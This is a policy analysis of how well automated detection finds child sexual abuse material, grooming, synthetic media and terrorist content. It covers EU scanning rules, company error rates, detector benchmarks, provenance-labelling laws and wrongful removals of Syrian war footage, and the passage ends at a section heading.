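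The ePrivacy exemption expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue scanning and accused the EU of "inaction" and "irresponsible failure" (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). According to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026), they relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service.

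Reports fell slightly, but the feared collapse didn't happen. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, although only a little over half concerned criminal material. The numbers often fluctuate, and the BKA said it could not yet establish a concrete link between the fall and the end of the exemption.

This doesn't show what would happen if scanning stopped, because four of the largest companies kept scanning. The National Center also forwards reports about public posts and stored files, which the rules on confidential messages do not govern, so some reports would have continued in any case. The BKA also had only a few months of data. The 2021 gap is a closer test, because a major company did stop scanning.

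Meister concluded from the second gap that the EU does not need a law permitting voluntary scanning. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, said the steady flow of reports disproved the government's warning that police would be working blind. The companies instead asked for a secure legal basis. Their position is reasonable, since a firm that scans without a clear legal right risks a lawsuit, and its lawyers could advise it to stop scanning, which Facebook did in 2020.

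The evidence about police reports supports Meister, but people who object to scanning gained little from the outcome. Companies kept searching the messages of users nobody suspected, and the requirement to publish yearly error figures had lapsed with the exemption.

The two gaps suggest that the largest companies will search for abuse images without being forced to, if they believe the law allows it. The gaps provide little evidence about small file-sharing sites, some of which did not install hash matching until a British regulator investigated them.

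The Council adopted the new interim law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, in late July 2026, and it runs until April 2028. It again covers grooming as well as abuse material, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*. However, Euronews reports that it does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

### Meta's narrower search since 2025

Companies can also choose to cut back voluntary detection. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would no longer search for every kind of breach of its rules and would focus on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. It would also require much greater confidence before its systems removed content.

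Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, justified the change by the number of mistaken removals. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and he estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong. Much of the content that Meta stopped looking for is offensive but lawful, so a legal duty to detect illegal content would not have prevented most of the change.

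Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 show some of the consequences. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, the share of views of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of two or three views in every 10,000. The share for bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

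On these numbers, Meta traded a small increase in harmful content for a large drop in wrongful removals. But removing less content reduces wrongful removals even if the tools are no more accurate, so the halving doesn't prove that detection improved. Meta also measured both changes itself.

Meta promised to keep searching for serious violations, including fraud. But within weeks, the manager of the team vetting suspect advertisers was telling staff to be cautious and reminding them of the company's "revenue guardrails".

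## How well software finds child abuse images and grooming

When Meta narrowed its automated searches in 2025, it kept looking for child sexual exploitation, the harm that companies have scanned for the longest. Errors are better documented here than for most harms, because the EU's 2021 exemption for scanning private messages required firms using it to report how often their tools were wrong. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024 from the five firms that reported: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo.

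| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Files flagged by hash matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items it had acted on and later restored after an appeal |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new images and grooming on which moderators took no action |
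| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions it reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate a rate, though it reversed decisions on 34 items |

None of these numbers is a false-positive rate, which requires both the number of wrong flags and the number of files scanned. Google published its wrong flags but not how many files it scanned, and Microsoft did the reverse. The figures also cover only false alarms, not the abuse material the tools missed.

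### Errors that nobody appealed

Google and Yubo asked people to check what the software had flagged. Meta counted as errors only the items it restored after a complaint, so it treated a decision as correct if the user was too ashamed to appeal or gave up on the account.

In 2023 users appealed against about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million actions, or 7%. Meta reversed about 11,600 of these, or 4.6%. If it was wrong equally often about the actions nobody appealed, it made about 164,000 mistakes that year. The true number is probably lower, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. If Meta judged the appeals correctly, its error rate could be anywhere between 0.32% and 4.6%.

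The European Commission's earlier *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) puts Meta's rate for 2022 at 0.06%. The rate rose more than fivefold within a year, mainly because more people appealed, so it is a weak measure of how well the software works. The share of actions that users appealed rose from 0.4% to 7%, while the share of appeals that succeeded fell from 12.8% to 4.6%. It is hard to tell how much of the later fall to 0.12% reflects better software.

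LinkedIn's error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the second half of 2021 no user appealed, which gave the company an error rate of zero. In the same period, its reviewers examined 75 files from the EU as possible CSAM and confirmed 31. Google's method would have given an error rate of 59%.

LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos in that period. If software flagged all 75 files, it wrongly flagged 44 of the 8 million, or 5.5 per million. Most of the flags were wrong despite this very low false-positive rate, because only about four files per million were abusive. The base-rate problem therefore occurs in practice as well as in hypothetical calculations.

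Appeals also come late in the process. Yubo restored about 50 of the 7,720 accounts it suspended in 2023, or 0.6%, while its published error rate was 20%. The rates differ because its moderators had discarded most of the wrong flags before anyone lost an account. The 0.6% rate is the better guide to how many users lost an account by mistake, while the 20% rate better shows how often a moderator looked at a conversation or picture and found no reason to act.

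### Matching known images

The best-known accuracy figure for hash matching is much better than Google's. The European Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one file in 50 billion. Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, gave it to the US Congress in 2019. At that rate, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items a year would produce one false match about every five years.

Google's reviewers still rejected 18 matches in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Google also uses its own matching tools, and the published figures don't explain the rejections. One likely cause is that the software correctly matched a file that should not have been on the list. In 2023 the European Commission said a reviewer might reject flagged material because the EU has no common set of hashes confirmed as illegal there, and because legal definitions differ between countries, notably between the EU and the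 United States. If this explanation is right, checking the list, rather than improving the fingerprint, would remove the remaining errors.

About 99% of Google's flags were correct, which is good evidence for a detection duty limited to known images. But that percentage is based on fewer than 3,500 flagged files over two years. Meta acted on more than 5 million items in the same period and published no comparable accuracy figure.

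Detection software, however accurate, can find abuse only in material it can scan. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) counted about 1,015,000 reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services in 2022 and 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of a wider fall in reports to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse.

### New and AI-generated images

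Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month, and more than 3,000 of them depicted criminal abuse.

Offenders use image generators in ways that weaken hash matching. Some add new abusive elements to a catalogued picture, which may change it too much for perceptual hashing to match it. Others sexualise an innocent photograph of a real child, so the result has no catalogued original to match. A platform needs a classifier to find pictures that hash matching misses in these ways.

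There is much less published evidence on classifiers than on hash matching. The European Commission reports that firms can set classifiers' accuracy well above 90%, but its example relies on a vendor's figure. Discord, a chat service, built a detector using CLIP, an open-source model that links images with text, and released it for free. The Commission reports that the detector found known and unknown material "with positive results" but gives no error rate.

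Google also uses AI to look for new images, but its published rate covers only hash matching. Yubo's rate covers new images and grooming combined. LinkedIn's 2021 figures probably reflect classifiers too, because 25 of the 31 files its reviewers confirmed were not on any list of known images.

Ofcom says it is highly confident in tools that detect new child sexual abuse images. The EU's figures can't show whether it is right, because they stop at 2024 and image models have improved a great deal since then.

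Realistic AI-generated images also make it harder for police to establish whether a picture shows a real child who may be in danger, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this problem. NCMEC has warned that the effort to find out can draw investigators away from children who need help.

### Grooming conversations

Of the five firms, only Yubo gives an error rate for grooming detection on a live service. According to the European Commission, moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations that Yubo's software flagged as grooming in 2024. The company reported 3,742 grooming cases in the EU that year. If those are the confirmed cases, its moderators also read about 560 flagged conversations that they did not confirm. But moderators can be wrong, since a tired reviewer may agree with the software too readily or dismiss a genuine case because its early messages look harmless.

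The Commission also cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which machine-learning methods for detecting grooming reached 92% accuracy, meaning that 92% of all their predictions were correct. This can't be compared with Yubo's 87%, which is the share of flags that were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 is grooming, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, and a detector that was right 92% of the time on both grooming and innocent conversations would flag about 80 innocent ones for each real case. Yubo's much higher share of correct flags suggests that its software flags only the clearer cases, that grooming is common among the conversations it examines, or both.

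The European Commission doesn't break down either figure by language, so neither is a reliable guide to performance in other languages. Grooming detectors learn from real grooming conversations, and in 2023 the Commission called access to such data the biggest obstacle to better tools. The obstacle is presumably greater for Latvian or Maltese than for English, because fewer people write in those languages and police have fewer transcripts. A law requiring grooming detection across the EU would therefore need separate tests in each language, since a tool that passed in English could still miss most cases in another.

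Companies and the public sent NCMEC about 7,700 reports of grooming concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,000 in 2024. These figures don't show how much of the rise comes from detection software and how much from an increase in grooming.

### Why police find half the reports irrelevant

A company bases its error rate on the decisions of its own reviewers or its own appeals process, but the police judge the same material by a different standard. According to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law. In 2023, 89,336 of 180,287 reports were criminally relevant, or about half, according to the Bundestag (2025). The proportion was still roughly the same in June 2026.

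Software errors alone are unlikely to explain why the BKA found about half of the German reports, 99,375 in all, irrelevant. If the tools behind the German reports had been wrong as often as Google's were in 2024, their errors would account for about 1,100 of the irrelevant reports. Even at Yubo's 13% error rate, they would account for only about 27,000. The rest would need another explanation, unless Meta's error rate, which is based on appeals, greatly understates its mistakes.

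One explanation is that the law differs between countries. American companies report to an American organisation, and a picture that meets their definition may be lawful in Germany. Conversations flagged as grooming may also be lawful there. Kerstin Claus, Germany's federal commissioner against child sexual abuse, said in July that online grooming affects nearly one in three people aged 14 to 17 but is not a criminal offence (DW, *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children*, 2026). A detector could therefore correctly identify the grooming of a 15-year-old and still produce a report the police can't act on.

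Reports may also contain too little information. NCMEC classed only 49% of its 2022 reports as "actionable", meaning they had enough detail to start an investigation, such as a user's details, the image and a possible location. It labelled the others "informational", either because they lacked such detail or because the image had gone viral and many people had already reported it. This test differs from criminal relevance, so the figure's similarity to the German share is a coincidence.

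Minors make up almost half of German suspects in cases involving sexual images of 14- to 17-year-olds. The Bundesministerium des Innern says that young offenders have often filmed themselves, or passed pictures to peers without realising that it might be a crime. Software that flags such a picture as a sexual image of a minor is correct, whether or not the picture is illegal. A hash list will miss a new picture until someone adds it, but a classifier can flag it the first time a teenager sends it. A duty to look for new images would therefore probably bring more of these cases to the police.

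Critics count all of this as error. Meister describes about half of the reports reaching the BKA as false. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party politician, objects that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. Her objection holds even if the software works perfectly, because a stranger has still looked at the picture. More accurate software would keep sending such reports, so a government that wants fewer of them would have to change what companies report or the law they apply.

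According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the BKA passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times on the basis of the 2024 reports. That is far fewer than the 106,353 relevant reports, partly because several reports can concern one suspect. Münch also said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect, and that he expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to store IP addresses for three months.

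More reports don't necessarily lead to more investigations. Danish police received 7,556 reports in 2022 and 10,918 in 2024, but the number of cases they opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to work through reports from as far back as 2018 that its police had not prioritised. Where police already have a backlog, requiring more detection may achieve little without more investigators.

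### Children identified and offenders convicted

The European Commission lists 22,473 children whom member states identified as victims in 2024. Germany supplied 19,344 of them, or 86%. That is the same as the number of sexual abuse victims in Germany's general police statistics for the year (18,085 children and 1,259 adolescents), which includes abuse unrelated to the internet. The Commission notes that the German figure may include such cases. Germany had declined to supply the statistics the EU law requires, arguing that voluntary scanning had no legal basis.

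Without Germany the total is 3,129, and some of those countries also counted victims whom police found by other means. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports, and found six in 2024 from 18,276 reports.

A low number of identified victims doesn't prove that scanning is useless. The child in a picture may live in another country, or police may have found the child years ago. Romania reported no Romanian victims and said this was because most of the material was already known internationally. Removing such pictures still spares victims from having them circulate further, and a report may lead police to someone who is abusing other children.

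The Romanian explanation points to a difficult choice for lawmakers. Hash matching is the most accurate tool, but it finds only images already catalogued, often of children whom police have already identified. Classifiers and grooming detectors make more mistakes but are more likely to reveal ongoing abuse. Requiring platforms to detect only known images would avoid most false alarms but give up much of the chance of rescuing a child.

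The data on convictions are no better. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures covered convictions resulting from NCMEC's reports alone. Estonia reported 4 convictions in 2024. Sweden reported 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Sweden counted only final judgments, so its later figures may rise as courts finish their cases. Other countries included convictions from other sources, and some supplied no figures.

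### Whether the figures justify scanning

The European Commission had to assess whether the benefits of voluntary scanning justified the intrusion on users. It concluded that the available data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but that there were "no indications that the derogation [the exemption that permits scanning] is not proportionate". It had used almost the same words in 2023. It also rejected any test based on how many children scanning rescues, because sexual abuse harms children so severely, and it called the contribution of voluntary reporting significant.

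Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that the legislator must show that a restriction on privacy is necessary and effective, and that missing data can't count in favour of the restriction. This is his strongest point, because the Commission's claim that thousands of children were identified relies heavily on figures that don't separate the victims whom scanning helped to find from everyone else.

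Some of his other criticisms go too far. He notes that the published error rates leave out human review and infers that the software must be even less accurate than it appears. But the Google and Yubo rates already measure the software alone, and review removes some of its mistakes before anyone acts. He also gives the "actual error rate" as 50–75%, citing the German police and the former commissioner Ylva Johansson. That figure counts every report without criminal relevance as a detection error, including correct matches to material that is lawful in Germany.

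Breyer is right that Yubo's error rates of 13–20% would affect thousands of innocent people on a large service, though Yubo itself probably made only about 1,900 wrong flags in 2023 and fewer than 700 in 2024. His claim that there is no evidence that scanning contributes significantly to convictions is harder to judge. The Swedish and Estonian figures show that it contributes to some convictions, but nobody has established how many of those offenders the police would have caught anyway.

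Governments could reduce this uncertainty without scanning more people. Austria already records which children it found through NCMEC's reports, and Sweden records which convictions followed from them. The companies could all count errors as Google does, by checking flagged files before any appeal. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2024, but none of the five companies used it for their 2024 reports, saying it had arrived too late.

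## How well software finds synthetic media

Tools that find synthetic media (pictures, sound and video that AI has generated or altered) detect only how a file was made. They don't detect harm directly, as tools that find child abuse images do, because AI-made files can be harmless and genuine files can do harm.

Suppose a platform receives a million images, 100,000 of them made by AI. Suppose 1,000 of the million deceive or injure someone, and AI made 400 of those. Even a perfect detector of AI images would miss the other 600 harmful images. It would flag all 100,000 AI images, of which only 0.4% are harmful.

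Knowing whether AI made a file is enough if the law only requires platforms to label synthetic media, but if they must remove harmful media, the file's origin is at best a clue. A recording of a company director ordering an urgent payment is far more suspicious if AI made it, while an intimate picture shared without consent harms its subject whether it is real or fake.

Whether media counts as synthetic is not always clear. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, a test of detectors, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told general-purpose AI models to count AI enhancement as AI involvement, but not ordinary cropping or compression. Many phones now sharpen photographs with AI, so a legal definition that broad could lead to warning labels on ordinary holiday pictures.

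### Published scores and real-world fakes

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that classifiers fail outside the laboratory. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, and ran freely available detectors on them. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

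The detectors' AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older datasets their developers had used to test them. Guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 has lost almost all its ability to tell fakes from genuine files, not half of it. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

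Commercial tools did better. The best ones classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. Of the images the best image tool flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Roughly 63% of the images in the collection were fake, far more than one would expect in an ordinary feed, where a smaller share of the tool's flags would be correct.

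Those tools date from December 2024, and progress on the same material has since been modest. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the product of their own company, BitMind. Its AUC was 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial tools in the original study.

The paper also reported a figure that vendors often leave out. At a threshold where the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. On a platform where one video in 100 is synthetic, about four out of five flags at that threshold would be wrong, and about three-quarters of the synthetic videos would still get through.

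### Generators the detector has not met

A classifier learns the traces that particular image generators leave, such as slight irregularities in texture or colour, but new generators leave different traces. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, without retraining, on images from 26 generators dating from 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50% accuracy on a set that was half genuine and half synthetic. Three labelled almost every image genuine and caught at most 0.2% of the AI images.

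After training on 12,660 pictures from the collection, one of those three detectors rose from 49.7% to 87.1% accuracy, and a new detector that the researchers designed reached 88.5%. But the new detector's accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two other recent collections. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine pictures in one and nearly half in the other.

A detector therefore needs regular retraining, and a tool that the law certified only once would soon be obsolete. Miyachi and Uys found that later versions of their product did better on images from generators that an older version had not been trained on, with AUC rising from 0.842 to 0.902. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they sell a detector that they update often, but the results of Ding and colleagues also support it.

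The most favourable recent result shows how well detectors can do with money, data and preparation. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 294,500 images, in which the synthetic images came from 42 generators. The organisers distorted half of the test images with up to five operations in a row, including blurring, compression and attempts to erase watermarks. The winning team achieved an AUC of 0.997 on untouched images and 0.972 on distorted ones.

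The winners had trained on millions of images, including output from leading commercial generators, and on distorted copies. The ninth-placed team scored 0.995 on untouched images, almost as high as the winners, but only 0.834 on distorted ones. A regulator who looked only at results on untouched images would have seen little difference between the two entries.

### Fakes that people actually share

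Contest images are generated from scratch, but harmful fakes often begin as real photographs. Yu and colleagues therefore searched news reports, fact-checks and social media for AI images already circulating, many of them presented as evidence for claims about public events. Their benchmark contains 600 of these images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Two of the researchers had been on the team that won the contest, so they were familiar with strong detectors.

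In one test, ten specialised visual detectors caught an average of 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. A general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did best, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%. If one picture in 100 on a platform were a fabrication of this kind, about 28% of Gemini's flags would be correct. The test did not include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

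General-purpose models have an advantage because they can draw on knowledge of the world. One of them, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. This is closer to checking a claim than to analysing pixels, and it brings the software nearer to deciding whether a picture misleads. But some of the models' success came from easier clues. When the researchers cropped out both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the claim from 12 posts, the share the models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data.

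Small edits were the hardest to find. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. For 17 of the 20 edits whose original photograph the researchers could find, most systems accepted both pictures. Combining a general-purpose model with a visual detector improved on the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairings, because the false alarms added up too.

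Fake video is no easier to detect. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues took the opening frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine video generators continue them. Seven traditional detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57 across the generators. Models trained specifically to detect AI video caught 46% of the fakes, but that fell to 1.4% after the researchers simulated what happens to a video as people share it online.

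The contest winner may have avoided a similar collapse, with only a small loss on distorted images, because the contest used still images and its entrants knew to expect distortion and trained for it. A platform could prepare in the same way, though it cannot foresee every edit and recompression.

With abuse images, companies limit the damage from false alarms by sending flagged files to human reviewers, who can usually see whether the software was right. This safeguard is weaker for synthetic media. Reviewers recruited for a study by Liang and colleagues recognised only 53% of the clips from closed-source generators as AI-made, and only 41% of those from one generator, Seedance 2.0. A moderator who checks a flag by eye may therefore add little, and would have to trace where the clip first appeared or find other footage of the event, which takes far longer.

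### Marks that the maker adds

Provenance data avoid most of this guesswork because the software reads a record instead of estimating a probability. A platform that finds a valid mark from an image generator has little reason to doubt that AI was involved. But viewers learn this only if the company behind the generator adds the mark, the mark survives editing and upload, the platform can read that format, and the platform shows the result. If each of these four steps independently worked 80% of the time, viewers would see a label on only about 41% of synthetic files.

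Someone determined to deceive can avoid provenance checks by using a generator that adds no mark, so the checks mostly catch people who were not trying to hide anything. Platforms have done badly even on test uploads that don't hide their origin, which are easier to catch.

In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator.

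The Washington Post tested eight platforms with a single AI video the same year. According to the paper's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a notice in the video's description. All eight platforms removed the clip's digital marker, so viewers there could not check where it came from.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

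| Platform | Share of AI uploads labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. Part of the remaining problem is that companies mark their files in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, explains that Meta AI records the origin of its images in an IPTC field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not appear to read that field. OpenAI and Google record the origin of their files in C2PA metadata, an industry coalition's format. A platform that looks for only one kind of metadata will miss many of the files that carry the other.

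A study of ordinary posts found a similar pattern. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, looked at top search results and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images. On Instagram, 23% of such posts had labels, but the sample included only 13.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that its results show voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an interest in that view, but the evidence supports him better here than it does for most harms. Reading a standard mark requires no judgement about what a post means, and Pinterest and LinkedIn already do it twice as well as TikTok. The case for a legal duty to detect based on ease of compliance is therefore strongest here. But the benefit is modest, because such a duty does not address most deliberate deception.

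Platforms also depend on AI companies to mark files, and legal requirements have not yet ensured that they do. Since 2 August 2026, California has required makers of large generative AI systems to offer the public a tool that detects their own output, and EU rules that took effect the same day contain related requirements. Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that month for Indicator's article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no such tool, and only one company's tool recognised all the images that its own generator had made.

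### Laws that require platforms to check

Some laws only require platforms to check files for marks of synthetic origin, while others also require them to judge whether unmarked files are synthetic.

| Law | Applies to platforms from | What the platform must look for | What it must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Hidden labels in metadata, the user's own declaration, and other traces of AI | Label the post |
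| India's amended IT Rules | February 2026 | Whether users declare synthetic content truthfully | Label the post |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2026 | Identical copies of an intimate image that someone has reported | Remove them |
| California's AI Transparency Act | January 2027 | Provenance data in a widely adopted format | Show it to users |

California's duty is the narrowest. It will cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users. ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires platforms to detect whether a file contains provenance data that meet a recognised standard, and to tell users when the data reliably show that AI generated or substantially altered the file. Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link, according to the California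 State Assembly. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* also bars platforms from knowingly removing such data where keeping them is technically feasible.

These provisions do not require platforms to guess about unmarked files or take anything down. They also do not depend on what a post says, unlike California's law on election deepfakes, which a federal judge struck down in 2025. If platforms still behave in January as they did in the Washington Post's test, many will be in breach from the first day. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the penalties are significant but that only state authorities can enforce the act, so users cannot sue.

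Because the duty covers only recognised standards, a platform might argue that a format it ignores is not widely adopted, which would allow the mismatch that IPTC described. A 2026 bill, AB 2713, proposed to extend the duty to system provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or associated with" content, according to CalMatters. "Associated" could cover records that a platform finds through a watermark or fingerprint after the metadata are lost. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Utah and Washington have enacted the same provenance requirements as California, with Washington's taking effect in February 2027.

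China's measures go further and require platforms to run a sequence of checks. A platform first looks for a hidden label in a file's metadata, and if it finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected AI content.

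The last of these steps again relies on a classifier, which makes errors. Ding and colleagues' new detector wrongly flagged about 10% of genuine pictures even on the collection it was trained for. A wrong "suspected" label harms a user less than a deleted post or a report to the police, but it can discredit a genuine photograph. Such mistakes also help people who want to dismiss authentic evidence as fake. The audits by Indicator and the Washington Post did not test the main Chinese platforms, so they don't show how well those platforms comply.

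India relies more on users to disclose synthetic media. Under amendments its government issued in February 2026, social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask people who post whether their content is synthetic. The services must then use reasonable technical measures to verify the answers and label any content found to be synthetic. The rules exclude routine good-faith editing, such as adjusting colours or compressing a file, which keeps some edited holiday photographs from being labelled synthetic.

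Verifying users' declarations is hard because a dishonest user will probably have removed any marks that identify the content as synthetic, leaving the platform to rely on a classifier. India's rules set no maximum error rate, but they give platforms a reason to label content when in doubt, because a service that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Indicator's March audit was too general, and came too soon after the amendments, to measure compliance with them.

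Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person in it, or someone acting for them, reports that it was published without consent. The act covers both genuine pictures and realistic AI fakes, so nobody has to establish whether an image is AI-generated. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rules.

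Under the American act, a platform has no duty to search for an image until someone reports it. It must then make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which it can do with hash matching, a far more reliable method than any of the classifiers above. British codes recommend hash matching for intimate images before anyone complains, whereas the American act leaves the victim to find the first copy. Because the American duty to search covers only identical copies, a platform can argue that it doesn't apply to a cropped version posted later, and the victim may have to report that version separately.

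## How well software finds incitement and terrorist content

Platforms need more context to judge terrorist videos and violent slogans than to judge intimate pictures shared without consent, which harm their subjects wherever they appear. A video of an execution can be propaganda on an extremist's account, news in a broadcaster's report and evidence in a war crimes trial. The International Criminal Court relied heavily on video from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander in August 2017, according to Scripps News.

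Whether a statement is illegal incitement also depends on who makes it, where and when. The European Court of Human Rights considers a statement's content, context and potential impact, and the speaker's personality and role, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The court does not protect speech that clearly incites violence, but a post is not terrorist content merely because it expresses sympathy. Under the EU's counter-terrorism directive, public provocation is a crime only if the speaker acted with terrorist intent and created a danger that someone would carry out an attack.

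"They must be driven out" may be incitement when a militia leader posts it just before a riot, and harmless when a historian quotes it. Software can pick up clues about the speaker and the timing from the account and surrounding posts, but it can only estimate what the speaker intends and what readers will do.

### Matching known videos and judging new ones

Software finds terrorist material by hash matching or with classifiers, according to Tech Against Terrorism Europe, a project that helps companies comply with EU rules. Hash matching works on terrorist videos much as it does on abuse images, but a match is weaker grounds for removal. A platform may be wrong to remove even a correctly identified execution video, because a hash list doesn't record why a user is posting it. EU rules on terrorist content protect material shared for education, journalism, art or research, or to raise awareness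 against terrorism. Britain's planned measure on terrorist content relies on hash matching, so platforms there will need reviewers who can spot such uses. Hash matching also can't catch an attacker's live stream, such as that of the 2019 Christchurch shooting.

A classifier can flag new footage, but it learns from examples the company chooses. EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness describe how a company might collect many Islamic State videos, label them extremist and train an algorithm on them. A resident's recording of the group's crimes may show the same flags, weapons and bodies, so the algorithm may flag it too.

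### YouTube's removal of Syrian war footage

YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos in June 2017. It soon reported that software had spotted more than 75% of the violent extremist videos removed in the previous month before any viewer had reported them, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*. YouTube also said the technology had more than doubled the number of such videos it removed.

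These figures include what YouTube removed by mistake. Hadi al-Khatib, a founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, told The New Arab that YouTube had closed some 180 channels connected with Syria since June. His group persuaded the company to restore about 20 of them, with some 400,000 videos. That is an average of about 20,000 videos per channel, so one wrong decision about an account can erase years of documentation. By 2021 the group had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, which Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, described as only a fraction of those deleted.

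Sarah El Deeb, an Associated Press reporter, told Texas Public Radio in 2017 that the software passed objectionable material to human reviewers, who decided whether to remove it. Reviewers probably add little protection if they see a violent clip without knowing who runs the channel or why. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter warned in March 2020, when the pandemic emptied their offices, that relying more on software might cause wrongful removals. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, told the Taipei Times in 2020 that AI was "notoriously context-blind".

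The restored videos show that YouTube made many mistakes, but not how often it was wrong. AI has improved a lot since 2017, and a current model might recognise a documentary archive if it could read the channel's captions and history. A tool that checks each upload separately doesn't have access to that history.

### Testing software on ordinary tweets

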